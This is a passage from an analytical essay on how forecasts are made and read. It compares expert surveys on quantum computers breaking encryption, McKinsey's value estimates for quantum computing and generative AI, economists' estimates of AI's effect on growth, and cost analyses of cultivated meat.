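| Very or extremely unlikely | 0–5% | 7 | 0 to 7 | 7 to 35 |
| **Average of 26** | | | **about 28** | **48 to 49** |

The 28% and 49% figures are therefore two readings of the same answers, not a confidence interval. The gap between them reflects how wide the answer ranges are. About half of this gap comes from the seven experts who chose "about 50%", which covers a range of 40 percentage points. The experts disagree far more than "28–49%" suggests, since seven put the chance below 5% and one put it above 99%. In the 2024 round, one expert wrote that the odds within ten years were near zero.

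Mosca and Piani argue that the wide ranges are justified because the experts are very unsure anyway. They add that a risk manager cares more about whether the chance of a disaster has passed 1% than about whether it has moved from 30% to 35%. They warn against treating the midpoint of a range as a best estimate.

Ivezic objects that the panel is small and shrinking, from 32 experts in 2024 to 26, so two or three people changing their answers could change the average strikingly. He is only partly right, because an expert who moves from "unlikely" to "about 50%" raises the upper average by 40/26, or about 1.5 points. The upper average rose by 15 points, from 34% to 49%, which would take about ten such moves. But some of the respondents also changed, which could account for part of the rise.

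The survey asks for an unconditional forecast, so the answers should account for anything that might stop the project, including money and politics. Some experts clearly considered this. Klaus Mølmer, a physicist in Copenhagen, pointed out in 2024 that governments and sponsors will have much less reason to pay for a code-breaking machine once the world has switched to encryption that quantum computers can't break. Another expert gave no date a probability above 50%, reasoning that within 20 to 25 years researchers will either have built the machine or found out what prevents it.

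Others have forecast much the same event in other forms. BCG's *How Quantum Computing Will Upend Cybersecurity* (2025) put the chance of breaking widely used encryption by 2035 at better than 50%, "at their current rate of development". The estimate is therefore conditional on that rate, which a hurried reader may miss. Project Eleven (2026), a company that published a model of the threat to cryptocurrencies, gave dates instead, and the machine is built in all three of its cases: in 2033 in the baseline, 2030 in the optimistic case and 2042 in the pessimistic one.

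*Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026) uses something very like the total-probability rule to forecast when a machine could break the elliptic-curve signatures protecting Bitcoin. It combines expert surveys, which centre on 2038–2040, with a model of how fast the hardware is improving, which centres on about 2052. Weighting the two equally gives about a one-in-six chance by 2035. Putting a quarter of the weight on the surveys lowers the chance to 8%, and putting three quarters on them raises it to 24%. Those two figures imply that the surveys alone would give about 32% by 2035 and the hardware model almost zero. The one-in-six estimate is therefore about half the surveys' figure, and how seriously to take it depends on how far one trusts the experts over the model.

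### The machine behind the trillions

McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor* (2026) estimates that quantum computing could be worth $1.3 trillion to $2.7 trillion to the companies that use it by 2035. This estimate does not measure sales. Chemicals, finance, transport and pharmaceuticals make up more than four fifths of the estimated value.

McKinsey calculates these figures by multiplying companies' costs by the share it assumes quantum computing will save, then adding up the results. For chemicals, it assumes savings of 20–50% on a projected $271 billion of research and development spending in 2035, or $55–135 billion. For catalysts, it assumes savings of 2–5% on $2,058 billion of costs. The calculation leaves out the chance that no suitable computer will exist in 2035. McKinsey also measures the savings against how companies work today, not against what other technologies will offer by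 then. Ivezic (2026), in *McKinsey Quantum Technology Monitor 2026*, a commentary on the figures, objects that ordinary computers and AI will have improved drug discovery by 2035, so the gain from quantum computing will be smaller than the estimate.

Companies would need much larger quantum computers than the best machines of mid-2026. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) compares two standard tasks. Factoring a 2048-bit number takes about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation. Calculating the energy of FeMoco, part of the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia, takes about 1,460 logical qubits and one billion Toffoli gates. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) also finds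 the two tasks similar in size, and assumes a machine of about a million physical qubits. The best machines of mid-2026 had about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, according to Gershteyn and Alber, and at most about a hundred logical ones.

The chemistry in McKinsey's estimate therefore seems to need roughly the machine that Mosca and Piani asked about, so their survey bears on it. But building that machine and finding a profitable use for it are different milestones, and factoring is unusual in how little separates them. Anyone who can factor the number can read the message. Babbush, King and colleagues (2025), in *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications*, divide the path to a useful application into five stages:

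1. discover an algorithm;
2. find particular problems on which it beats ordinary computers;
3. connect those problems to a real need;
4. work out what machine the job requires;
5. put it to work.

Shor's algorithm passed the first three stages at once. Researchers have found the third stage very hard outside code-breaking and the simulation of molecules and materials. Babbush and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote in late 2025 that no quantum application had yet shown a conclusive advantage on a problem of real-world consequence.

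Holzmann (2026), in *From Promise to Practice*, asks what happens if quantum computing succeeds scientifically but fails industrially. Her own field, quantum chemistry, shows how that could happen. The exponential speedup is relative to exact calculations, which chemical companies rarely use because they are impossibly slow for molecules of the size that matters. Companies use quicker approximations, and many rely on simple statistical models that involve no quantum mechanics. These methods are good enough for most molecules. The opportunity lies in materials whose electrons interact strongly, where the approximations fail. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (2026) supports her on this narrower point. A high-accuracy method on ordinary computers did not reach the precision chemists want for four difficult systems, including FeMoco. That shows the calculation is hard,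 but not whether a company would change a decision because of the answer.

The case for finance and transport is weaker. *Quantum Leap in Finance* (2025) reports that algorithms suited to optimisation problems, such as choosing a portfolio, mostly offer a quadratic speedup, which reduces a task of a million steps to about a thousand. But each quantum step is much slower and more expensive than an ordinary one, and Babbush and colleagues think that a practical advantage within the next two decades will probably require more than a quadratic speedup. Finance and transport together account for $600 billion to $1.1 trillion of McKinsey's total, more than two fifths of it, and much of that is optimisation. McKinsey expects companies to get value earlier by giving a quantum computer only the hardest part of a problem. That may happen, since some methods work better in practice than anyone can prove.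 McKinsey (2026) concedes in its summary of the report that most applications are still experimental or hybrid and that returns are hard to quantify.

Useful machines could also arrive before code-breaking ones. The 2024 survey asked separately about commercial applications of processors too small to threaten encryption, and more than half of the experts who answered put the chance at about 50% or higher within five years. A machine could even break RSA but take too long to count in the survey, which sets a limit of 24 hours. The estimate of 1,400 logical qubits comes with a running time of nearly five days. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a proposed design with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits that would need almost a month. *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely*, from the research firm Forrester, treats practical use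 and code-breaking together, projecting both by 2030 and attributing them to the same advances.

The total-probability rule shows what is missing between the survey and McKinsey's estimate:

P($1.3 trillion of value in 2035) = P(machine in time) × P(value | machine) + P(no machine) × P(value | no machine)

The survey's estimate of 28–49% is close to the first factor. Neither Mosca and Piani nor McKinsey gives the others. If, to take an invented figure, the chance of turning a working machine into that much value by 2035 were one in five, the first product would be 6–10%. One in five may be too high, because a machine that starts running in late 2035 would count as a success in the survey but earn nothing that year. The second product is probably small, because much weaker computers would have to be enormously successful. The survey's fifteen-year figures are 21 to 23 percentage points higher,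 but a machine that arrived between the tenth and fifteenth years would be a technical success too late for McKinsey's date.

### Scenarios as planning tools

Consultancies can reasonably reply that their scenarios are meant as planning tools, not forecasts. A chemical company can work out what it would do if quantum computers worked, whom it would hire and which competitors would benefit, without knowing how likely that is. Nobody has a sound basis for a precise probability anyway, and a made-up 12% would look more scientific than it is. McKinsey's wording fits this defence. It writes that quantum computing "could" deliver the value, and states under the sector figures that they are not definitive projections.

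The defence is strongest for small, reversible decisions. In McKinsey's customer survey, companies with quantum budgets spent an average of about $6 million on developing uses. Suppose a company spends that much every year for ten years and would gain $600 million if the technology worked. The $60 million is worth spending if the chance of success is above 10%, so the decision is the same whether the experts' figure is 28% or 49%. But the company needs to know whether the chance is nearer 20% or 2%, which it can't learn from the scenarios.

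Planning scenarios should include one in which the technology disappoints, because companies have to plan for that too. McKinsey's two quantum scenarios are called conservative growth and optimistic growth. A chemical company may not need a scenario without quantum computers, since its executives already know what their business looks like without them, but someone about to invest in a company that makes them does.

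McKinsey itself sometimes treats its numbers as forecasts rather than planning tools, updating them in response to new evidence. *The Year of Quantum* (2025) put the market for quantum computers in 2035 at $28–72 billion, and McKinsey explained that it gave a range because technical progress, adoption and scaling could vary so much. A year later McKinsey narrowed the range to $43–71 billion, having raised the lower figure after seeing how many companies were willing to spend.

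On the page for investors, under the heading "Expected value by 2035", McKinsey values quantum technology companies at $1.2–2 trillion. It multiplies the projected market for all quantum technology, $60–100 billion, by 20. In statistics, an expected value is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. McKinsey's figure has no such weights, so an investor who took it literally would be paying as if success were certain.

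Investment in quantum start-ups rose more than sixfold in 2025, to $12.6 billion. Ivezic thinks figures like these lead to even larger ones, because executives and investors who see them fear missing out. That is plausible, but his only evidence is his own observation, and investors also had technical progress to respond to that year.

Headline writers simplify probabilities as well as scenarios. The news site Yellow ran the survey under the title *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*, which omits the lower figure of 28% and replaces RSA with Bitcoin. Replacing RSA probably understates the danger, since Bitcoin's signatures take a smaller machine to break. Green Queen similarly changed "could reach" to "to reach" when it reported McKinsey's cultivated meat figure. Readers who doubt Yellow's headline can find the lower figure and the spread of answers in the survey,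 but those who check Green Queen's will find only McKinsey's "could", with no probability.

### Why a detailed scenario seems likely

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, because more things have to be true at once, but it also tends to make the scenario more believable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone, and they found it in professional forecasters. In 1982 they asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the first group's question also covered a suspension that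 followed an invasion.

McKinsey's pages on pharmaceuticals describe in detail a future in which quantum simulation helps to find better drug candidates, and companies test fewer compounds in the laboratory and begin to move parts of clinical trials onto computers. For that to happen by 2035, somebody has to build a suitable quantum computer, its answers have to beat those of ordinary computers for molecules that matter, drug companies have to reorganise their research around it, and regulators have to accept the results. If each step has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.6⁴, or 13%. Many readers would guess higher, because no single step looks unlikely.

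Multiplying the probabilities can also make success look too unlikely, because the steps are seldom independent. If someone builds the machine, money and talent will go into finding uses for it, which makes the later steps likelier than they look now. If the machine has a 60% chance and each of the three later steps has a 75% chance given the ones before it, the result is 25%, about twice the earlier figure. A sceptic can also make almost anything look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps.

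The chance of failure is easy to underestimate because a technology can stall for dozens of reasons, most of them dull, and each looks unlikely on its own. Holzmann's example of a quantum computer that works perfectly but that few companies need makes a poor story, and neither of McKinsey's growth scenarios includes it.

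## Sales, value at stake and economic growth as measures of scale

McKinsey expects the value of quantum computing to its users in 2035 to be thirty to forty times the sales of the computers themselves. Forecasts by different organisations often differ because they too measure different things, and a better estimate of the technology's chance of success would not close such a gap.

### Five measures of one product

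Suppose a program reads invoices and enters them in a company's accounts. In a country with an output of $1 trillion a year, a million companies each spend 200 hours a year doing this work by hand, at $30 an hour. The program would halve that time, saving each company 100 hours, or $3,000, a year. A subscription is $1,000 a year. For 600,000 of the companies, the trouble of installing the program would outweigh the savings. The other 400,000 would gain by buying it, and five years after the launch 100,000 of them have done so.

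| Measure | What it counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | Subscriptions that year | | 100,000 |
| Seller revenue | What the maker takes in | 100,000 × $1,000 | $100 million |
| Value at stake | What users could gain if every company that would benefit bought the program | 400,000 × $3,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Technical potential | The work the program could do at every company, whether or not it paid | 1,000,000 × $3,000 | $3 billion |
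| Effect on national output | Extra goods and services the country produces | 100,000 × 100 hours × ½ × $30 | $150 million |

The last row counts only half of the saved time because freed time produces something only if people use it for other productive work. Of the 10 million hours saved, 5 million go to serving more customers and the rest go to longer lunches and extra meetings. The calculation ignores what the people who write the program could have made instead.

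A market-research firm could publish a figure of $100 million for this product and a consultancy $3 billion, even if they agreed on all the facts. Estimates of the same measure can also differ, since the value at stake falls from $1.2 billion to $800 million if the forecaster deducts the cost of the subscription.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. If the maker cuts the price to $200 and sales double, the revenue that interests an investor falls to $40 million, while the effect on national output that interests an economist doubles to $300 million.

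Value at stake also differs from the profit that companies make by using a technology. If every company saves the same amount, competition may force them all to cut their prices, and their customers get the benefit. In *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), a debate compiled for Goldman Sachs clients, the bank's head of equity research, Jim Covello, doubted that AI would make the companies that use it more valuable, because competition would eliminate the gains.

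### McKinsey's 63 use cases

Generative AI produces content such as text, images and computer code on request. In *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), McKinsey estimated that it could add $2.6–4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. McKinsey built this total from 63 use cases, each a specific application to a business problem with measurable results, such as a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

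McKinsey estimated how much the use cases in each business function would cut costs or raise sales, and expressed the gain as a share of current spending on that function. The gain is 30–45% in customer service, 20–45% in software engineering, 10–15% in research and development, 5–15% in marketing and 3–5% in sales. A function on which the world spends $1 trillion would contribute $300–450 billion at the customer-service rate. These five functions account for about three quarters of the total estimated gain.

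The annual total of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion is a value at stake, since it includes a bank's savings from needing fewer call-centre staff but not the sales of the firm that supplied the chatbot. It is also a conditional estimate, in the sense of the previous section, because it assumes that companies have put the use cases to work, with no date for when that happens. The range reflects uncertainty about how much each use would save, so it isn't a range of likely outcomes for 2030 or any other year.

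McKinsey added that the total would roughly double if it included AI built into ordinary software for tasks outside the 63 use cases. The headline figure could therefore be $4 trillion or $8 trillion, depending partly on which uses are counted.

McKinsey made a separate estimate for growth, in which generative AI could raise labour productivity, the output of an average hour of work, by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year until 2040. The result depends on how fast companies adopt the technology and on what workers do with the time it frees. Over 17 years, 0.1 points a year adds up to less than 2%, and 0.6 points to about 11%.

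These measures are easy to mix up. An MIT Sloan article on forecasts of AI's effects put Goldman Sachs' estimate, a rise in world output of $7 trillion or 7% over ten years, next to McKinsey's, which it gave as growth of $17.1–25.6 trillion annually. McKinsey's figure, which covers all kinds of AI, is the yearly benefit once the uses are in place. Annual growth of that size would raise world output by roughly a fifth in the first year alone.

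### From tasks to growth

Estimates of growth usually start from the tasks that make up people's jobs. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a result from growth theory called Hulten's theorem. It says that the gain in a whole economy's productivity is roughly the share of its tasks that a technology affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, fills in the chain for the United States over ten years:

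tasks exposed to AI × share worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, meaning output relative to all the labour and capital used, by 0.66% over a decade, or 0.53% once he allows for AI helping less with hard tasks. He estimates that output would rise slightly more, by about 0.9% over the same period, which adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth each year.

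Goldman Sachs started from a similar list of tasks. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) used a US government database of more than 900 occupations and judged that AI could do 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity, up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale. They left out jobs done mostly outdoors or by physical labour. On these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter of US work, from 46% in office administration to 6% in construction. When they varied the difficulty limit and let AI help with physical work, the share ranged from about 15% to 35%.

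*The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* estimated that AI could raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 points a year for the ten years after adoption becomes widespread, or about 15% in total. In *Gen AI*, the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs gave 6.1% as the gain in US output over the next decade. The 6.1% therefore seems to be the part of the full 15% effect that arrives within that decade. If the same 15% were spread over twenty years, it would add only 0.7 points a year.

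| | McKinsey (2023) | Goldman Sachs | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work affected | 63 use cases worldwide | 25% of US work tasks | 19.9% of US tasks |
| Share worth automating | All 63 | All of it, eventually | 23% within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks |
| Saving | 3–45% of spending, depending on the function | Differs somewhat from Acemoglu's | 27% of labour cost |
| Speed of adoption | No date for the total | Ten years once use is widespread | Included in the 23% |
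| Freed workers move to new tasks | Only in the separate growth estimate | Yes | No |
| What the result measures | Value at stake | National output | National output |
| Result | $2.6–4.4 trillion a year | 15% in the end, 6.1% within ten years | 0.9% within ten years |

According to *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, a news report on the bank's reply to Acemoglu, two differences explain over 80% of the gap between the bank's estimate and his. The first is the share of tasks that AI affects, which is 25% in the bank's estimate and 4.6% in Acemoglu's. The second is whether freed workers move into other work and new kinds of task appear. Changing one input at a time in Acemoglu's calculation shows which input matters most to his result.

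| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 25% of tasks exposed, not 19.9% | 0.9% |
| 56% of labour cost saved, not 27% | 1.5% |
| All exposed tasks worth automating, not 23% | 3.1% |
| All three changes | 8% |

The 56% comes from an experiment with programmers, which Acemoglu left out because the task was so simple. Even so, doubling the saving raises the estimate much less than assuming that every exposed task is worth automating.

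Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, because it estimated how many tasks would be profitable to automate within ten years. Computer vision often needs cameras and a system designed for each workplace, whereas an office worker can open a language model in a browser. The 23% is therefore probably too low for generative AI. Goldman's economists still had some sympathy with the figure and accepted that many exposed tasks may not be worth automating within ten years.

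*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reruns the chain with a much larger saving. It starts from workers who were 1.81 times as productive with AI as without it, and assumes that newer models cut the time per task by another 8% a year. After five years, workers with AI would be 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175%. Putting 175% in place of 27% gives:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 20%

This is nearly thirty times Acemoglu's result, partly because the calculation leaves out the share of tasks worth automating. It also treats a productivity gain as a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the time, a saving of 64%. With that saving, the calculation gives about 7%, and restoring Acemoglu's 23% for the share of tasks worth automating lowers the result to 1.7%. The experiments may well be a better guide to the saving than the early studies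 Acemoglu used, but most of the jump to 20% comes from the arithmetic.

### What economists expect for growth

None of these estimates comes with a probability. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked participants for unconditional forecasts, forecasts under different scenarios, and the probability of each scenario. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

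The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, slightly more than the 2.4% of the previous five years. The other groups gave almost the same figure. Most official and private forecasts for the period are about 2%, so the economists may have been allowing for a modest boost from AI. Only about 3% of the invited experts took part, and they were younger and more often European than the invited group as a whole. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers to correct for this, but the results changed little.

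The survey described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for the moderate one and 39% for the slow one. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, but not how many companies use it.

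Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.3% a year to 2029 and 3.5% in 2045–49, though AI experts expected 5.3% in the later period. The economists' low and high estimates for 2045–49 (the 10th and 90th percentiles) were far apart, at 1% and 7%. In their written reasons, the economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. Others pointed to the time it takes to build power plants and data centres, or to an ageing population and trade wars.

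The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study also gives the effect of the extra percentage point of growth in dollars. By 2050 the US economy would be worth $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast. A newspaper could report the same answers as "one extra percentage point" or as "$11 trillion a year", which sounds much larger. Cumulative and annual gains are also easy to confuse. Karger and colleagues cite a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection that AI will raise productivity and output by a total of 1.5% by 2035. Goldman's 1.5 is the gain in each year, so the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

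By December 2026, after the survey had closed, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the survey's slow scenario, AI handles half of freelance programming jobs of that length by the end of 2030. The slow scenario therefore already looked out of date, at least for software, and the 39% probability economists gave it now seems too high.

Better AI alone might not change the economists' growth forecasts much. If their overall forecast is 2.5% and they expect 3.3% in the rapid scenario, they must expect roughly 2.4% in the other two combined. Raising the chance of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50% would then lift the forecast only to about 2.8%. (This is rough, because medians don't combine exactly as averages do.) Karger and colleagues likewise found that economists disagreed about growth mainly because they disagreed about what very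 capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Evidence about AI's effects on companies would therefore do more to change an economist's forecast than evidence about the models themselves.

### Adoption forecasts

Murphy and colleagues asked their AI panel about use, a measure that falls between AI's capabilities and its effect on output. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%, compared with an estimated 4% or so in November 2024. The experts also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 1%, and driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. They expected 15% of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support, up from 6% at the time.

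The economists in the later survey expected less AI use at work than the AI panel did. They forecast that AI would assist 10.1% of work hours in 2030, or 24.2% in the rapid scenario, and 40% in 2050. This is a large difference for nearly the same question asked only months apart. The starting figures shown to each group don't explain it, since the economists saw a higher one (3.35%) than the AI panel (2%).

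Either figure sits awkwardly with Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks, because workers had nearly reached that share in 2024 if an assisted hour and an affected task are about the same thing. Putting the hours into his chain gives the following gains by 2030:

- at 18% of hours, 0.18 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 2.8%
- at 10.1% of hours, 0.101 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 1.6%

Both are well above his 0.7% for a whole decade. They are probably too high as forecasts, though, because someone who asks a chatbot one question in an hour may count as assisted without having saved a quarter of the hour's cost. Hours of use are closer to units sold than to value because they measure how far a technology has spread, and the saving has to be estimated separately.

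Murphy and colleagues also give an example of experts expecting progress too late. In 2025 their median expert put a 60% chance on AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems. Another, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved using AI in November 2026, fourteen years before the deadline. Most of the experts clearly didn't expect this so soon. Their adoption forecasts aren't necessarily too low by a similar margin, because adoption, unlike a proof, depends on customers.

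### From faster work to more output

The chain assumes that a saving on a task becomes a saving for the economy. Software is a good place to check this because programmers adopted AI early and much of their work leaves a public record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

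A simple model shows how a 180% increase in coding speed can lead to only a 30% increase in releases. Besides writing code, a team has to decide what to build, review the code, test it, and put it in front of users. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time per release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or 77% of what it was, so the team can make 1 / 0.77, or about 1.3 times, as many releases. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the team could make only about 1.56 times as many, because the other work would still take 64% of the original time.

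The model is an illustration, and the true share of coding may be different. The 180% is also the top of a range, so the typical loss between code and releases may be smaller. But a similar loss should occur in any job where AI speeds up one step and people have to do the next. For example, a lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast still has to wait for the other side to read them.

The flat downloads suggest a further loss, since users have limited time to try new software and may benefit little from a 30% rise in releases. But release counts could miss some value, because companies write many programs for their own use and never release them publicly. If a company used AI to automate its own accounts, the data would show more coding but no release, even if the company saved a great deal of money.

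This is evidence against growth forecasts that apply a saving measured on a single task to a whole job. It casts the most doubt on the 175% in the larger version of Acemoglu's calculation. It also casts doubt on McKinsey's 20–45% for software engineering, if much of the spending on software engineering goes to work other than coding. We can't infer from it how AI will eventually affect software output, because the other steps could also get faster.

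### The case that the potential arrives later

Goldman Sachs' economists argue that small effects are normal when a technology is new. In *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Briggs and his colleague Devesh Kodnani point out that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer came more than a decade after the inventions. The gains showed up in national statistics only once about half of the businesses concerned had adopted the technology. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors before the motors raised productivity, and on this view software companies will have to reorganise reviewing and testing before faster coding raises theirs.

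Acemoglu partly agrees. He told Nathan and Grimberg's readers that he differed with Goldman more over timing than over the technology's ultimate promise, and he was open to AI transforming science over 20 or 30 years. His ten-year estimate also relied on doubts about how fast models would improve, and those doubts look much weaker after the progress of 2026. He could still be right about output, since breakthroughs take time to reach factories and hospitals.

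Goldman Sachs estimated a potential gain from AI of 1.5 percentage points a year, but expected AI to add only 0.4 points to US growth by 2034. Briggs and Kodnani chose the lower figure partly because adoption would be slow. Their ordinary forecasts also already included some technological progress, so adding all of AI's effect would count part of it twice, and productivity growth in rich countries had been slowing anyway. A reader who sees only the 1.5 figure would think Goldman expected nearly four times as large a boost in 2034 as it did.

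The economists also seem to expect the benefit of AI to build up slowly while other things hold the economy back. They forecast growth of 2.5% for both 2025–29 and 2045–49, but other long-run forecasts have US growth slowing to 1.3–1.6% by the later period. The economists' margin over those forecasts therefore grows from about half a point to about one point.

The comparison with electric motors is limited because it considers only technologies that succeeded. Many other inventions had small effects in their first decade and never had larger ones. This matters less for generative AI than for cultivated meat, since millions of people already use AI at work and the open question is how much they gain from it.

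Forecasters have already begun to raise some inputs. In June 2026, Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of the share of US jobs that AI could displace over ten years from 6–7% to over 9%, as PYMNTS reported in *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*. The bank changed its method at the same time, so better AI alone can't explain the increase.

A forecast that the gains will come "later" is hard to prove wrong unless the forecaster gives a date. Briggs and Kodnani gave one when they forecast that AI would start to have a measurable effect on US output in 2027.

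## How future costs are estimated

Forecasts of when people will start buying a lot of a physical product depend largely on what it is expected to cost to make. In *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat*, the pessimistic analysis that influenced the Rethink Priorities panel, Humbird (2021) estimated that bulk cells would have to cost no more than about $25 a kilogram for producers to sell 100,000 tonnes a year, the panel's lowest threshold. Processing, packaging, distribution and profit would at least double that, so shoppers would pay the price of a premium steak for nuggets or mince. At $2 a kilogram, roughly what ordinary meat costs to produce, cultivated meat could compete for several hundred million tonnes.

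Forecasters can estimate a technology's future cost by adding up what a plant would cost to build and run, or by extrapolating from a past fall in the cost of the same technology or another one.

### Adding up the cost of a plant

The cells grow in a liquid, the growth medium, which contains sugar, amino acids (the building blocks of protein) and growth factors (proteins that make cells multiply). Humbird estimated the cost of a kilogram of wet cells in five steps:

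1. From the chemical make-up of an animal cell, he calculated how much sugar, oxygen and amino acid it needs to grow, and how much waste it gives off.
2. He worked out how many cells a vessel can hold before something stops them growing.
3. He designed a plant around that limit, with 24 vessels of 20,000 litres. It would cost $328 million and make 6,800 tonnes a year.
4. He spread the cost of the plant over ten years at 7.5% interest, which comes to $48 million a year.
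5. He added ingredients, labour, energy and upkeep, and divided the total by the output.

The estimated cost was $37 a kilogram: $19 for amino acids and sugar, $3 for growth factors, $12 for the plant, and $3 for filters, energy and labour. The $48 million a year comes to only $7 a kilogram, so the $12 for the plant seems to include maintenance and insurance as well.

The second step explains much of the expense. Cells can fill about a quarter of a vessel before the mixture becomes too thick to stir well, but their own waste usually stops them long before that. Ordinary cells would double twice, reaching 7 grams of cells a litre, before the ammonia they produce poisoned them. Humbird therefore assumed cells with an improved metabolism that could reach 110 grams a litre, which fills about 11% of the vessel. Larger vessels cost less per litre, but bubbling enough gas through the liquid to remove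 the cells' carbon dioxide can kill them. In his model the cheapest size is 50,000 litres. He also modelled perfusion, in which pumps replace the medium continuously while a filter holds the cells back. The cells can then reach 195 grams a litre, but the filters only work with vessels of up to 2,000 litres, so the plant would need 96 vessels and the cost would rise to $51.

Humbird had no market price for very pure amino acids in the quantities he needed, because nobody had ever ordered that much. He compared the prices and production volumes of existing amino acids and found that the price falls by a factor of about 3.7 for each tenfold increase in volume. His $37 estimate therefore applies to an industry that already makes 100,000 tonnes of cultivated meat a year. At a tenth of that output, his formulas for amino acids and growth factors would put the cost at over $100. Cost and adoption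 partly depend on each other, because companies need large volumes to lower their costs but cannot sell those volumes until costs fall.

One way to lower the cost is to feed the cells a hydrolysate, a mixture made by breaking down soya protein with enzymes, instead of separately purified amino acids. That would bring the total to $22, but no existing hydrolysate could feed cells without supplements.

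### Why three analyses reached such different costs

CE Delft's *TEA of cultivated meat* (Vergeer, Sinke and Odegard, 2021) started from what companies were using and paying at the time, then changed one assumption after another for a plant making 10,000 tonnes a year.

| Scenario | What changes | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High use and high current prices of medium | $22,421 |
| 2 | Average use and prices | $1,708 |
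| 3 | Low use and low prices | $150 |
| 4 | Growth factors become over 1,000 times cheaper | $116 |
| 5 | Albumin and similar proteins become 100 times cheaper, and cells need a fifth as much | $17.72 |
| 6 | Investors wait 30 years to get their money back instead of 4 | $8.04 |
| 7 | Each production run is 25% shorter | $7.16 |
| 8 | Cells are larger | $6.43 |

Of the future changes, cheaper proteins reduce the cost by far the most, and without them it stays above $100. The next largest reduction comes from investors who accept slower repayment. Vergeer and colleagues spread the $450 million cost of a plant evenly over 30 years, at $15 million a year, which would repay investors without interest. The best case is $13.40 with a four-year payback and would be about $10 with Humbird's financing terms.

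The first version of the analysis had a lower best case, the $5.66 that Just Food reported. That case combined larger cells with four times as many cells per litre, which would have filled the vessel and left no room for medium. Dullaghan and Zhang of Rethink Priorities noticed this while comparing the cost analyses, and CE Delft removed the scenario. The first version also used the price of a hydrolysate that its seller described to a journalist as organic fertiliser. Switching to a food-grade price added only $0.29 a kilogram.

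Risner, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary Techno-Economic Assessment of Animal Cell-Based Meat*, gave the widest range, from $437,000 to $1.95 a kilogram. Nearly all of the range comes from the amount of medium used and its price. Their first scenario uses about 1,160 litres of medium for each kilogram of meat, at $376.80 a litre, which is about $436,000. Their last uses 7 litres at $0.24, or $1.70, leaving 25 cents for everything else. It assumes free growth factors, cells that double in 8 hours instead of 24, and vessels completely full of cells. They meant this scenario to show what a price of about $2 would require, and they counted only the main vessels, so even $1.95 is a minimum. They also suggested that luxury products could be viable with the technology of the time, although they estimated that making the meat that way would cost more than forty times the price of the caviar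 they compared it with.

| | Humbird | Vergeer and colleagues | Risner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the vessel filled with cells | 11% | 17.5%, or 25% in the best case | 5% to 100% |
| Hygiene | Clean rooms | Food-industry standard, no clean rooms | Food-industry standard, contamination ignored |
| Price of FGF2, a growth factor, per gram | $69–812 | $1.3–2.3 million, then over 1,000 times less | $2.05 million, then nothing |
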